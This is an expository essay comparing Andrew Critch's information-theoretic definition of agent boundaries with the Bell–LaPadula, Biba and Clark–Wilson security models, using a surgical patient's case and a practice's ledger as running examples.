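# Confidentiality, integrity and noninterference as models of agent boundaries

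## Agent boundaries and the security ideas applied to them

An agent's boundary is the part of it through which its inside and the outside world influence each other. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and senses, and an office network has a firewall. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposed a mathematical definition of boundaries in terms of information. In this definition, a boundary is intact to the extent that outside influence gets in only through the agent's perceptions and information about the inside gets out only through its actions.

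Anyone who wants an AI system to respect a person's boundary has to write that boundary down as some sort of rule. Computer security researchers have worked on similar rules since the 1970s, and three of them are the obvious ones to try first. *Confidentiality* requires that information reach only those allowed to have it. *Integrity* requires that only trusted sources or procedures affect data or decisions. *Noninterference*, a stricter relative of both, requires that nothing one party does change what another party observes.

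### Why researchers want a formal boundary

Standard solutions to a bargaining problem depend on what each side gets if the talks fail. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch pointed out that this fallback means little unless something protects it from the other side. For many people, that protection is a home they can return to. Critch generalised the home to a membrane, a term he used broadly enough to include fences and national borders, and held that the membrane's location is not just a matter of the agent's own opinion.

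Critch also hopes that very different agents could recognise the same boundaries. Mutual information and causation take much less human background to explain than most human preferences do, so in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) he conjectured that creatures with little else in common would find it easier to agree on norms stated in those terms. He labelled this speculation. He goes further in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), which concerns civilisations that cannot talk to one another and each try to guess the moral verdict the others would give. He argues that they would converge on "stealing is bad", where stealing means violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what.

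An agent can recognise a norm without obeying it, and Critch warned in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that AI systems would probably not discover and obey such norms of their own accord. A reviewer of that essay found the central role of boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and thought that Critch had offered little compelling mathematics for it. That criticism seems fair when applied to the claim that civilisations would converge on such norms, but the definition of a boundary can be used without accepting that claim.

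In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, said his goal was formal injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. The injunctions were part of his Open Agency Architecture, a plan to keep a very capable AI confined and release only those of its plans that verifiably met stated safety criteria. One criterion was to be that a plan not violate human boundaries. This criterion was limited. According to an account of the architecture quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), it would cover deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not deaths from cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. Davidad also agreed that clean air and water would need separate rules.

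His priorities have since changed. By January 2026, when he and tutor vals published a long dialogue, davidad had grown more hopeful about AI systems themselves and was steering his programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, towards formally verified software and hardware. He also called the idea of non-overlapping individuals an approximation, though an important one. But the need he described in 2024 remains, because nobody can check whether a plan respects boundaries until someone has defined a boundary.

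### Critch's definition

Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. The *viscera*, V, are the agent's inside. The *active boundary*, A, is the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, which amounts to the agent's actions. The *passive boundary*, P, is the part that the outside mostly controls, which amounts to the agent's perceptions. The *environment*, E, is everything else.

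For a poker player, V includes her memory of the cards, her plan and her pulse. A consists of her bets and remarks, and P consists of what she sees and hears. E includes the table, the other players and her drink. Normally, she sees another player's bet, thinks, and makes her own bet, which changes the state of the table. Influence thus runs from E to P to V to A and back to E.

If someone slips a sedative into the drink, E acts on V without her sensing it, which Critch calls *infiltration*. If a sensor hidden in her chair records her pulse, V acts on E without her doing anything, which is *exfiltration*.

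To put a number on either, Critch uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the amount (usually in bits) by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X when one already knows Z. It is zero exactly when Y adds nothing to what Z has already told. With a prime marking the next time step, the definitions are:

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

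Infiltration is how much the present state of the environment helps predict the agent's next inside and next actions, for an observer who already knows the agent's present inside, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much the agent's present inside helps predict its next perceptions and the next state of the environment, for an observer who already knows the agent's present actions and perceptions and the present state of the environment. Mutual information is symmetric, so the direction comes from the order in time. "Agg" combines the values from all the time steps into one. Critch doesn't specify how, but mentions an average, a discounted average and a maximum.

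Infiltration measures how much an observer could learn, not how much the player suffers. Suppose the chance of a sedative in her drink is one half, the sedative always puts her to sleep, nothing else would, and nothing she perceives or does beforehand reveals it. Infiltration at that step is one bit. If the chance is one in a hundred, infiltration drops to about 0.08 bits, although the sedative is just as strong. If every drink at the table contains the sedative, infiltration drops to zero, because an observer learns nothing from looking at the drink. The result therefore depends on which histories of the world one treats as possible and how likely one considers each. It also depends on the choice of Agg. A single drugging adds almost nothing to an average over every second of a lifetime, but it may determine the whole score under a maximum. Someone writing a rule against drugging people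 would presumably want the maximum.

Zero infiltration is connected to autonomy. Critch defines a *decision rule* as a function that takes V, A and P, but not E, and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. Such a rule can describe the agent perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In that case, the outside world affects what the agent thinks and does next only through what it has perceived. Exfiltration has a corresponding rule for the environment, which leaves out V. Critch reserves the term "living system" for something whose boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain this whole arrangement.

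Every real boundary leaks to some extent, and Critch allows for this. He calls the structure an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system off from another. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives airborne viruses as an everyday example of a leak inward and the faint fields from brain activity as an example of a leak outward.

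The split between A and P is more doubtful. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who has worked on related formalisms, objected in the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that some parts of a boundary seem to belong to both sides or to neither. Critch replied that one could break the boundary into very fine features and assign each to whichever side controls more of it, as measured by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result. Garrabrant agreed that this gives a definition but doubted that the resulting categories are natural. This matters in practice because if the poker player blushes, whoever writes the rule will have to decide whether the blush is an action of hers or a leak.

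### A patient, her surgeon, her insurer and her employer

A medical case involves more parties than a card game, and what each may know and do varies more. A woman has a tumour that a surgeon will remove. An insurer will pay for the operation, and her employer has to manage without her for six weeks.

Her V includes her organs and the tumour, as well as her memories, fears and intentions. A is what she says, writes and signs. P is what she sees, hears, reads and feels. E includes the surgeon, the insurer, the employer and the hospital's file on her, which is not part of her even though it describes her.

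The scan that finds the tumour is exfiltration, since it carries information out of V while the patient lies still. The anaesthetic and the surgeon's blade are both infiltration, and the blade is davidad's example of a crossing that a person may consent to. So far the formulas identify the right events, but they do not distinguish welcome crossings from unwelcome ones.

Then the surgeon's office sends the diagnosis to the insurer, and a clerk there mentions it to the employer. Neither step adds to exfiltration, because the diagnosis was already in E, in the hospital's file, and an observer who knows E gains nothing by looking inside the patient. Yet most people would call the clerk's remark the worst of the breaches. Infiltration has a similar problem. If the patient gets a forged letter saying that the tumour is harmless, it reaches her through her eyes, as an honest letter would, so infiltration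 stays at zero even if she cancels the operation because of it.

### Policies, mechanisms and the parties to them

In security, a *policy* states what must hold, for instance that an employer may learn the dates of a patient's absence but nothing about her diagnosis. A *mechanism* enforces the policy, such as a locked cabinet or a program that checks each request for a file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. It says an attacker succeeds by causing an action or a transfer of information that the deployment policy would deny, and it treats the architecture that prevents this separately. The distinction helps identify what went wrong when an employer learns a diagnosis. The hospital's policy may have let every employer read every file, in which case better locks won't help, or the policy may have been sound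 but a clerk could get around it, in which case the mechanism needs fixing.

A *domain* is a party or component whose actions and observations a policy treats as one unit. The surgeon could be a domain, or the whole surgical team could be one, in which case the policy does not limit what team members tell one another. A *principal* is a party that can own information, hold authority and set policy. The patient, the surgeon, the insurer and the employer are principals. The hospital's billing software would not be a principal, though it could be a domain. A *label* marks how secret or how trusted data or a party is. Secrecy and trust are independent, so the patient's recollection of her blood type may deserve a high secrecy label and a low trust label, while a laboratory's measurement of it may deserve a high label on both.

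In this vocabulary, Critch's definition has one domain for the agent and one for everyone else. It did not cover the clerk's remark because the insurer and the employer are in the same domain.

### How the two sets of ideas line up

Several writers have described agent boundaries in terms close to those used in security. Garrabrant wrote in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) that keeping information inside maintains the inside's privacy, and that stopping outside features from controlling the inside maintains its free will. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* likens the ability to observe something to read privileges on a computer, and the ability to control it to write privileges. Allison Duettmann drew a parallel in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (2023) with object-capability programming, a style in which no component can directly read or tamper with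 another's contents. A component has to send a request, which the receiver handles by its own internal logic.

None of them matches exfiltration with confidentiality and infiltration with integrity. The last column of the table shows these matches, which are inferred.

| Boundary idea | Security idea | What the sources state | What is argued here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Breach of confidentiality | Garrabrant: keeping information in maintains privacy | Zero exfiltration is a confidentiality policy with one secret, V, and one permitted way out, A |
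| Infiltration | Breach of integrity | Garrabrant: keeping outside control out maintains free will | Zero infiltration is an integrity policy with one permitted way in, P |
| Consent | Permitted exception to a policy | Critch: to respect a boundary is to approach it by consent | Consent to a crossing can be written as a deliberate change of label |

The argument for the pairing is that both kinds of rule forbid every flow across a line except by a stated route. Critch's formulas are coarser because they distinguish only between routes, which is why the forged letter got through. A confidentiality policy distinguishes between recipients, and an integrity policy between trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. A policy for the patient therefore has to specify which sources and recipients are allowed, as well as which routes.

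There is also some disagreement over whether exfiltration is a wrong. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* counts only infiltration as a boundary violation and treats exfiltration as a question of privacy and mind-reading. Ranking infiltration above exfiltration is hard to defend when a leaked diagnosis could lead an employer to dismiss someone, and the security tradition doesn't support it.

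Consent is the least settled part of the comparison. Critch gives the example of two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, who open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because Bailey's own decision rule keeps running and leads Bailey to open up. The example conveys the idea but doesn't show how to state the exception formally. Duettmann listed as an open question how to extend Critch's formalism to "boundary protocols" such as verbal consent or an administrator's login, and davidad said in 2024 that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. Security designers have had to write exceptions into working systems, so consent is probably where their methods can contribute most.

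Another standard security requirement is *availability*, which means that those entitled to use a system can use it. *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) treats it together with confidentiality and integrity in a single model of access control for AI agents. Critch's two formulas have no counterpart to it. If the insurer stops answering the patient's letters, she goes without her operation even though nothing has crossed her boundary by a forbidden route. The closest idea in the boundaries literature is davidad's injunction against excluding humans from cooperation, which he called the most ambitious of his injunctions.

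## Deciding what may leave: the Bell–LaPadula model

The best-known confidentiality policy began as rules for paper documents. Under US military regulations, a person may see a classified document only if they have a high enough clearance and need it for their work. In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted computers that people with different clearances could share, and it hired the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, to work out what such computers would have to guarantee. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a first answer, which later volumes refined. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) called the resulting model the most widely accepted basis for verifying the security of systems, but argued that it was inadequate.

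### Subjects, objects and labels

In this model, a *subject* is a running program, which acts for a user. An *object* is anything that holds information, such as a file. Each has a label made up of a level (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, such as the projects the information belongs to. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. For example, secret {medical, billing} dominates confidential {medical}, but secret {medical} and confidential {billing} are not comparable because each lacks the other's compartment.

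In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) showed that labels of this kind form a *lattice*. In a lattice, any two labels have a *join*, the lowest label that dominates both. The join of secret {medical} and confidential {billing} is secret {medical, billing}.

Denning derived this structure from what it means for information to flow. If information may go from A to B and from B to C, then banning it from going directly from A to C achieves nothing, so the ordering has to be transitive. A result computed from two inputs has to carry a label that dominates both inputs' labels, because otherwise someone could publish a secret number by adding zero to it.

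### No reading up, no writing down

The *simple-security property* allows a subject to read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. This rule alone is easy to defeat. Suppose a surgeon's assistant who is cleared to read a patient's diagnosis copies it into an appointment calendar that anyone may see. The patient's employer then reads the calendar and learns the diagnosis, although neither the employer nor the assistant has broken the rule.

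Bell and LaPadula noticed this problem at the end of their 1973 report. The remedy was the *star property*, which Bell (1974) put into a convenient form in *Secure Computer Systems*. Each subject has a current level, which may be lower than its full clearance. It may read an object only if its current level dominates the object's label. It may add to an object without reading it only if the object's label dominates its current level, and it may both read and write an object only if the two levels are equal. So the assistant can't have the diagnosis open and write in the public calendar at the same time. Bell argued that once someone copies secret material into a public file, the file's label is wrong and the system can no longer control what happens to the contents.

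A third requirement, the *discretionary-security property*, is that every access must appear in an access matrix, which lists which subjects may use which objects and how.

Unlike Critch's definition of exfiltration, these rules also cover what an insurer's clerk does with the diagnosis, because the label stays on the diagnosis after it has left the patient.

### The patient's labels

In this example, the rules apply to people. The patient, surgeon, insurer and employer are the subjects, and there are only two levels, open and confidential. The surgeon's clearance is confidential {medical, consent}, the insurer's is confidential {billing, consent}, the employer's is confidential {work}, and the patient's is confidential with all four compartments.

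| Information | Label | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Her diagnosis | Confidential {medical} | Patient, surgeon |
| Her small talk | Open, no compartments | Everyone |
| Her signature on the consent form | Confidential {consent} | Patient, surgeon, insurer |

The signature needs a compartment of its own. A reader needs every compartment on a label, so marking the signature {medical, billing} to share it with the surgeon and the insurer would keep it from both.

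The star property forbids much of what the people in the table ordinarily do. While the surgeon has the diagnosis open, she can't write the insurer a bill or tell the employer that the patient will be away for six weeks. The patient has read her diagnosis too. If she is still at that level, she can't sign the consent form, because its label lacks the medical compartment. She can't chat with a colleague about the weather either, since the rule depends on what she has been reading, not on what she says. In Critch's definition, her actions are the one legitimate way for information to leave her, and the star property closes that route even though it is meant to protect her.

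Bell's 1974 rules let a subject close its secret files, lower its current level and then write at the lower level. McLean, who credits the point to Debbie Cooper, could make sense of this only by making the odd assumption that a program remembers things until its current level changes. A program that remembered everything could read a secret, lower its level and write the secret at the lower level, while the star property would be stricter than necessary for programs that remembered nothing. An operating system can enforce the assumption by wiping a program's memory when its level changes. But the insurer's clerk will still know the diagnosis after closing the file, and so will any AI agent that keeps notes between tasks.

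### Labels that only rise

When information is about to flow to a destination whose label is too low, a system can refuse the flow or raise the label. Refusal stopped the surgeon's bill. Raising gives the destination the join of its old label and the incoming information's label. The destination's label can therefore keep rising as more information flows in, although raising seems more accommodating than refusing.

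Suppose a hospital moves a nurse's shift because of a patient's operation. The staff rota now depends on confidential medical information and takes on that label, as does any canteen order based on the rota. Combining information joins its labels, which can raise a label but never lower it. Some systems that Denning surveyed, including ADEPT-50, did not lower a file's label even when new contents replaced the old ones. In the long run, everything that people use together ends up secret, an effect that researchers have since measured in AI agents. The join causes this, so a label scheme without military levels has the same fault.

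Raising a file's label can also leak information. Denning pointed out that the file may disappear for a user who could read it before, and that someone could use the disappearance as a signal. For example, an employer learns something when a rota entry they could see yesterday is no longer visible today.

None of this violates the model's definition of security. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that their theorem would still hold under access rules that never gave any user any information.

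As a practical remedy, Bell's 1974 report introduced *trusted subjects*, which are exempt from the star property. He insisted that a subject should be exempt only if someone had shown that it would not mix information in the way the property was designed to prevent. That condition is sensible, but it is not part of the mathematics, which allows any set of subjects to be exempt. The model also has no rule for what a trusted subject may release, or to whom. The hospital would have to trust the surgeon so that she could send bills, and the patient so that she could talk. The insurer would want its clerk trusted too, so that he could confirm the dates of the patient's absence to the employer, but the star property would then no longer stop him from mentioning the diagnosis.

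### System Z

McLean's best-known objection is a hypothetical system that he called System Z. It starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. When a subject asks for any type of access to any object, the system does the following:

1. It lowers every subject and every object to the lowest possible label.
2. It enters the permission in the access matrix.
3. It grants the access.

In the hospital, the employer would ask for the diagnosis, and the hospital would relabel every file and every person "open" before handing over the file. With only one label left, nobody reads above their clearance or writes below it, and the access matrix lists the permission. Every state of the system therefore satisfies all three properties, so the system counts as secure under the model although anyone can get anything.

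The problem with Bell and LaPadula's definition of security is that it applies to states one at a time. Their *Basic Security Theorem* holds that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and every action leads to another secure state. This is true by induction whatever property of states is used to define "secure", even a badly chosen one. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem can be proved for models that are obviously not secure.

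Some readers dismissed System Z as stupid or bizarre. Good (1986) defended McLean in *The Foundations of Computer Security*: "The problem is not the system, it is the acceptance criteria." The question was why the accepted definition of security allowed System Z, which nobody was proposing to build.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model was only meant to cover three aspects of security, not everything people mean by the word. Anyone who disliked System Z could add a condition to exclude it. He also gave a case where a designer would want a rule that lowers labels, as System Z's does. Forward observers carry a computer into the field and may have to destroy its secrets before capture. The machine overwrites every file and then relabels the blank files as unclassified.

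Bell is right that lowering a label can be harmless, as when the secrets have been overwritten first. But he also noted that the model represents only the relabelling, not the overwriting. The model therefore can't distinguish a machine that has erased its secrets from one that has published them. I think he thereby concedes most of McLean's point.

### Tranquility

The condition that excludes System Z is *tranquility*. Bell distinguished two versions:

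- **Strong tranquility:** the labels on objects never change after the initial state.
- **Weak tranquility:** the label on an object changes only at the explicit request of a subject with the authority to change it.

McLean had already considered and rejected this answer. He wrote that tranquility was not part of the model as its designers stated it in 1976, and that one of their own rules for Multics, an operating system of the period, violated it. Bell answered that the condition was in the 1973 report, which is only partly true. The first theorem in that report holds all labels fixed, but a revised theorem a few pages later allows the labels on objects to be lowered. A version of System Z that lowered only the labels on objects would have satisfied the revised theorem.

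Strong tranquility excludes System Z, but it also means the patient could never have the label on her diagnosis lowered, even if she wanted her employer to know. McLean thought any model without exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical. Multics followed something closer to the weak version. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a label stayed fixed unless someone used a special privilege or gave up the object, for instance by deleting it.

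Weak tranquility doesn't specify who may change labels or what changes they may make. If every subject may relabel every object, System Z satisfies it. Anyone who adopts weak tranquility for the patient's diagnosis still has to decide whether the patient, the surgeon or the hospital may release it.

McLean tried judging actions as well as states. Under his definition, a secure action can't change labels and grant a new access at the same time, which excludes System Z. He admitted that it still allowed someone to lower an object's label while nobody was using it. For example, the hospital could lower the file's label at night and hand the file over in the morning.

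### How much of exfiltration the rules cover

The Bell–LaPadula model regulates acts listed in advance, such as reading a file or appending to it, but exfiltration can happen in other ways. If a hospital treats scanning a patient's tumour as a read, the rules can govern the scan. They do not cover what someone learns from seeing the patient blush, because that involves no request for access.

Designers can extend the list. Bell's 1974 report considered a file whose name is itself secret. An unclassified directory would reveal the name, so the directory needs a label too. Similarly, a hospital that guards a patient's file still reveals her illness if it puts her name on a public list for the cancer ward.

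Information can also flow when something doesn't happen. If a clinic phones only with bad news, patients learn something when it doesn't call. In Denning's example, a program sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b started at some other value, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b. Denning's rules cover such *implicit flows* inside a program by requiring b's label to dominate a's. She excluded covert channels, such as one program's effect on how busy the computer is, but Critch's measure includes them.

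Following the Bell–LaPadula rules therefore doesn't rule out exfiltration, though later work proved that rules of this kind guarantee noninterference under strict assumptions about what each operation can read and alter. An agent can also break the rules without exfiltrating anything, as the clerk's remark to the employer showed.

Both properties also leave her file open to tampering. If the access matrix allows it, a stranger at the open level can add a false test result to the file, because writing upward reveals nothing.

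## Deciding what may enter: the Biba and Clark–Wilson models

A policy that keeps a stranger from adding a false test result to a patient's file has to consider how far to trust whoever is writing. Kenneth Biba addressed this problem for the same Air Force programme in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many people need to read it, so its secrecy label has to be low. But military planners would depend on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single label can't express both requirements, so Biba gave every subject and object a second one, an *integrity level*. An object's integrity level depends on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it, whereas its secrecy label depends on the damage from disclosure.

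Biba used "integrity" to mean that part of a system can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. He made no claim about whether the code was good, and he assumed somebody had already checked that the part worked as intended. His policies only had to stop others from corrupting it afterwards.

Biba illustrated this limit with threats to a person's body. A knife attack is external and direct, poison hidden in food is external and indirect, and neglecting one's own health is internal. A policy can keep likely attackers away from the victim and out of the kitchen. Biba thought internal threats could be blocked only by certifying that the person can and wants to take care of himself, and he left their computer equivalents to program verification. Davidad's criterion for AI plans has a similar gap, since it would probably not cover deaths from cancer.

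### Strict integrity

Biba's best-known policy, *strict integrity*, is the Bell–LaPadula model turned upside down. It has three rules:

- A subject may read an object only if the object's integrity level is at least as high as its own.
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own.
- A subject may call on another subject for a service only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

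The first two rules keep untrusted information out of trusted objects, however many intermediaries it passes through. A subject can read only objects at or above its own integrity level and write only to objects at or below it, so an object it writes to can't have a higher level than one it read. This holds at every step in a chain, so the last object is never more trusted than the first.

Suppose the surgeon and her advice have a high integrity level, the patient and her consent a medium one, and an advertisement for a miracle cure a low one. The patient may listen to the surgeon but not to the advertisement, which seems sensible. But she also may not listen to anyone else below her level, such as a neighbour who had the same operation. The surgeon can't listen to the patient describe her symptoms, because the patient's level is lower. The patient can't even phone the surgeon, because that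 would be a request to a subject at a higher level.

Strict integrity is also too permissive, because it doesn't distinguish between trusting someone and consenting to what they do. The surgeon may write to anything at or below her own level, so the policy would let her sign the patient's consent form, or operate without one.

Compartments, which work as they do in secrecy labels, don't solve this. If the consent form carries a compartment that only the patient holds, nobody else can sign it. But her label now includes that compartment, so she may read only objects whose labels include it. The label on the surgeon's advice doesn't, so she can no longer listen to her surgeon. On a computer, a user could read the advice with one program and sign the form with another, but a person still remembers what she has read when she signs.

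Biba expected people's integrity levels to follow from considerations much like those behind their secrecy clearances. He reasoned that someone trusted not to reveal information was unlikely to tamper with it, and that "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided." The insurer's clerk is a counterexample, because he may keep perfect accounts and still tell the employer about the diagnosis.

### Letting the level fall, or leaving the reader to judge

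Biba's *low-water-mark policy* lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted object it has read. After each reading, the new level is:

new level of the subject = min(old level of the subject, level of the object)

The patient starts at medium integrity. Hearing the surgeon's advice doesn't change her level, because the minimum of medium and high is medium. On the way to the hospital she sees the advertisement at a bus stop, and her level drops to low. She can no longer sign the consent form, which is at medium. Talking to the surgeon again doesn't restore her level, because the minimum of low and high is low. High-integrity information never raises a level, just as nothing lowered a secrecy label once information had been combined.

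Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable". A subject could lock itself out of objects it needed to modify, and the only remedy was to reinitialise the subject. An operator can do that to a program but not to a patient. The policy also makes her easy to obstruct, since her employer could prevent the operation just by showing her an advertisement.

In another version, an object's level falls when a less trusted subject writes to it. This makes the damage visible but doesn't prevent it, and Biba thought the version unsuitable for a computer system. He also described an audit version that blocks nothing and records the least trusted information that could have affected each item. Such a record might be useful in a hospital, where a note that the patient changed her mind after reading an unsigned letter would give the surgeon a reason to talk to her without taking away her right to decide.

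Biba's *ring policy*, named after a protection mechanism in the Multics hardware, keeps levels fixed. Subjects may read anything but may not write to objects above their own level, so each subject has to check what it reads. This is closer to how people treat competent adults, and it is the closest of Biba's policies to Critch's idea of zero infiltration. Both let an agent perceive anything and forbid outsiders to alter its inside directly, though the ring policy exempts outsiders trusted at least as much as the agent. Biba admitted that the policy gave weaker assurance, because it depends on how well each subject checks what it reads.

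### Clark and Wilson's procedures

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, started from commercial practice. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about disclosure, and have long had their own ways of preventing fraud and error. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop met that October in response to the paper.

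Bookkeepers don't let a trusted employee change the accounts at will. They require everyone to use set procedures and divide the work so that no one person can complete a fraud. Clark and Wilson's model accordingly attaches to each piece of data a list of the programs that may change it. Users get permission to run particular programs on particular data, not permission to read or write. The model has four elements:

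- **Constrained data items** are the data whose integrity matters, such as account balances.
- **Unconstrained data items** are everything else, including whatever arrives from outside.
- **Integrity verification procedures** check that the constrained items are in a valid state.
- **Transformation procedures** are the only programs that may change constrained items.

Nine rules connect these elements. People carry out the certification rules, marked C, by examining programs and lists. The computer applies the enforcement rules, marked E, every time someone uses the system.

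| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly establish whether the constrained items are valid |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data, and the certifier must list the items it may work on |
| C3 | The list of who may run what must separate duties |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what happened |
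| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input must turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input is |
| E1 | Only listed transformation procedures may change constrained items, and only the items listed for them |
| E2 | A user may run only the procedures, on only the data, listed for that user |
| E3 | The system must establish the identity of anyone who tries to run a procedure |
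| E4 | Only those who certify procedures may change the lists, and they may not run what they certify |

If a verification procedure finds the data valid and every transformation procedure preserves validity, the data stay valid. This is the same induction as in Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, and McLean's objection to that theorem applies here too. The conclusion is useful only if the definition of "valid" is sound, and Clark and Wilson left that definition to whoever uses the model.

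### A ledger and six frauds

Suppose the surgeon's practice starts the day with 1,000 in its account. The insurer pays in 200, the practice pays a supplier 50, and the day ends with 1,150. All four figures are constrained items, and the verification procedure checks that they agree:

opening balance + receipts − payments = closing balance

1,000 + 200 − 50 = 1,150

| Attempted fraud | What the books would show | What stops it |
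|---|---|---|
| A clerk takes 100 and types 1,050 over the closing balance | 1,000 + 200 − 50 ≠ 1,050 | E1 blocks the typing, and the check under C1 would reveal the mismatch |
| The receptionist runs the payment program to send herself 50 | 1,000 + 200 − 50 − 50 = 1,100 | E2, and E3 if she pretends to be the bookkeeper |
| A supplier bills 500 for an order worth 50 | 1,000 + 200 − 500 = 700 | C5, if the intake program has to compare bills with orders |
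| A programmer supplies a payment program that pays out 60 and records 50 | 1,000 + 200 − 50 = 1,150 | C2, when someone examines the program, while E4 stops the programmer from listing it himself |
| The bookkeeper pays 50 to a supplier he has invented | 1,000 + 200 − 50 = 1,150 | C3, because other people have to place the order and confirm the delivery |
| A clerk pockets the insurer's 200 and records nothing | 1,000 − 50 = 950 | C1, but only if the check includes the bank statement or the insurer's records |

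Checking the arithmetic exposes only the first fraud. In the others, the figures agree with one another but not with what happened, so someone has to compare them with the world. *Commercial Security*, a page of teaching material from Cambridge, treats this comparison as the basis of the Clark–Wilson model. The data represent something about the business, so staff can count the stock and compare the money with the ledgers. Clark and Wilson likewise compared verification to an audit, which reconciles the books with the outside world.

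The bookkeeper's fraud shows why Clark and Wilson emphasised *separation of duty*, dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. One employee orders the goods, another confirms their arrival, and a third pays. A false payment then needs three people to cooperate. The rules can't stop all three from conspiring, but Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people at random, so that conspirators could not rely on being assigned together.

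Separation also fails if one of the people controls another. If the employee who confirms deliveries signs whatever the bookkeeper gives him, the bookkeeper is in effect making both decisions. Li, Mao and Zdancewic made the general point in *Information Integrity Policies* that separation helps only if the parties are in some sense free of each other's influence.

### How far integrity mirrors confidentiality

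Biba described strict integrity as the "dual" of the secrecy policy, meaning that it reverses the direction of the rules. Li and colleagues explain that a confidentiality policy limits who can read data and where the data will go, while an integrity policy limits who can write data and where the data came from. The formal condition for both can be identical. In *Language-Based Security*, Chong tells his students that it is "exactly the same", with untrusted data in place of secret data.

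This symmetry lets researchers reuse some confidentiality mechanisms to enforce integrity. Shockley and Lee showed that mechanisms designed for Bell–LaPadula could implement Clark and Wilson's enforcement rules. In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld enforced several kinds of integrity with a program monitor originally designed to control the release of secrets.

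Clarkson and Schneider extended the symmetry to quantities. In *Quantification of Integrity*, they defined *contamination* as the amount of information about untrusted inputs that someone who already knows the trusted inputs can learn from the trusted outputs. *Leakage*, the established measure for confidentiality, has the same form:

Contamination = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input)

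Leakage = I(secret input; public output | public input)

Critch's formulas have this form too, although neither source makes the comparison. Contamination is the same as infiltration if the environment is the untrusted input, the agent's present inside, actions and perceptions are the trusted input, and its next inside and actions are the trusted output. A similar substitution turns leakage into exfiltration. Everything the patient perceives is therefore trusted input in Critch's infiltration formula, even the forged letter about her tumour.

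For a time, the symmetry between confidentiality and integrity seemed to break down. Researchers found that a policy that lets some secrets be released must also stop attackers from influencing which ones, so confidentiality then depends on integrity. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) restored the symmetry by showing that endorsement, the deliberate raising of a trust label, depends on confidentiality in a corresponding way. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) still derives new definitions by exchanging the roles of attacks and secrets.

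The symmetry is therefore useful, but it covers only the part of integrity concerned with where information comes from. Clarkson and Schneider also defined *suppression*, which measures how much of the correct information fails to reach the output. Three ways of delivering the surgeon's advice, adapted from their examples, show how suppression differs from contamination. Suppose the advice is either "operate" or "wait", and the patient initially considers the two equally likely.

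- If someone staples an advertisement to the advice sheet, there is contamination but no suppression, because all of the advice is still there.
- If a bad phone line turns each answer into the other half of the time, there is one bit of suppression and no contamination, because no untrusted party has contributed anything.
- If a stranger intercepts the message and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse it, there is one bit of each.

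Reversing the definition of suppression gives a measure of how much a public output fails to reveal about the correct public output, which has no bearing on whether a secret leaked. Clarkson and Schneider concluded that suppression has no counterpart in confidentiality, and that Clark and Wilson's policy has no obvious one either. In the abstract of the journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), they wrote a little more cautiously that suppression has no "interesting" counterpart.

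Most importantly, the symmetry leaves out correctness. Suppose a common programming error makes the practice's accounting program start adding at the second entry, so it calculates 200 − 50 = 150 instead of 1,150. Every input was trusted and no outsider influenced the result, so contamination is zero and Biba's rules are satisfied, but the balance is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider analysed this kind of error in a program that adds ten numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Leaving out the first number suppresses exactly one bit, which is all the information that number contained.

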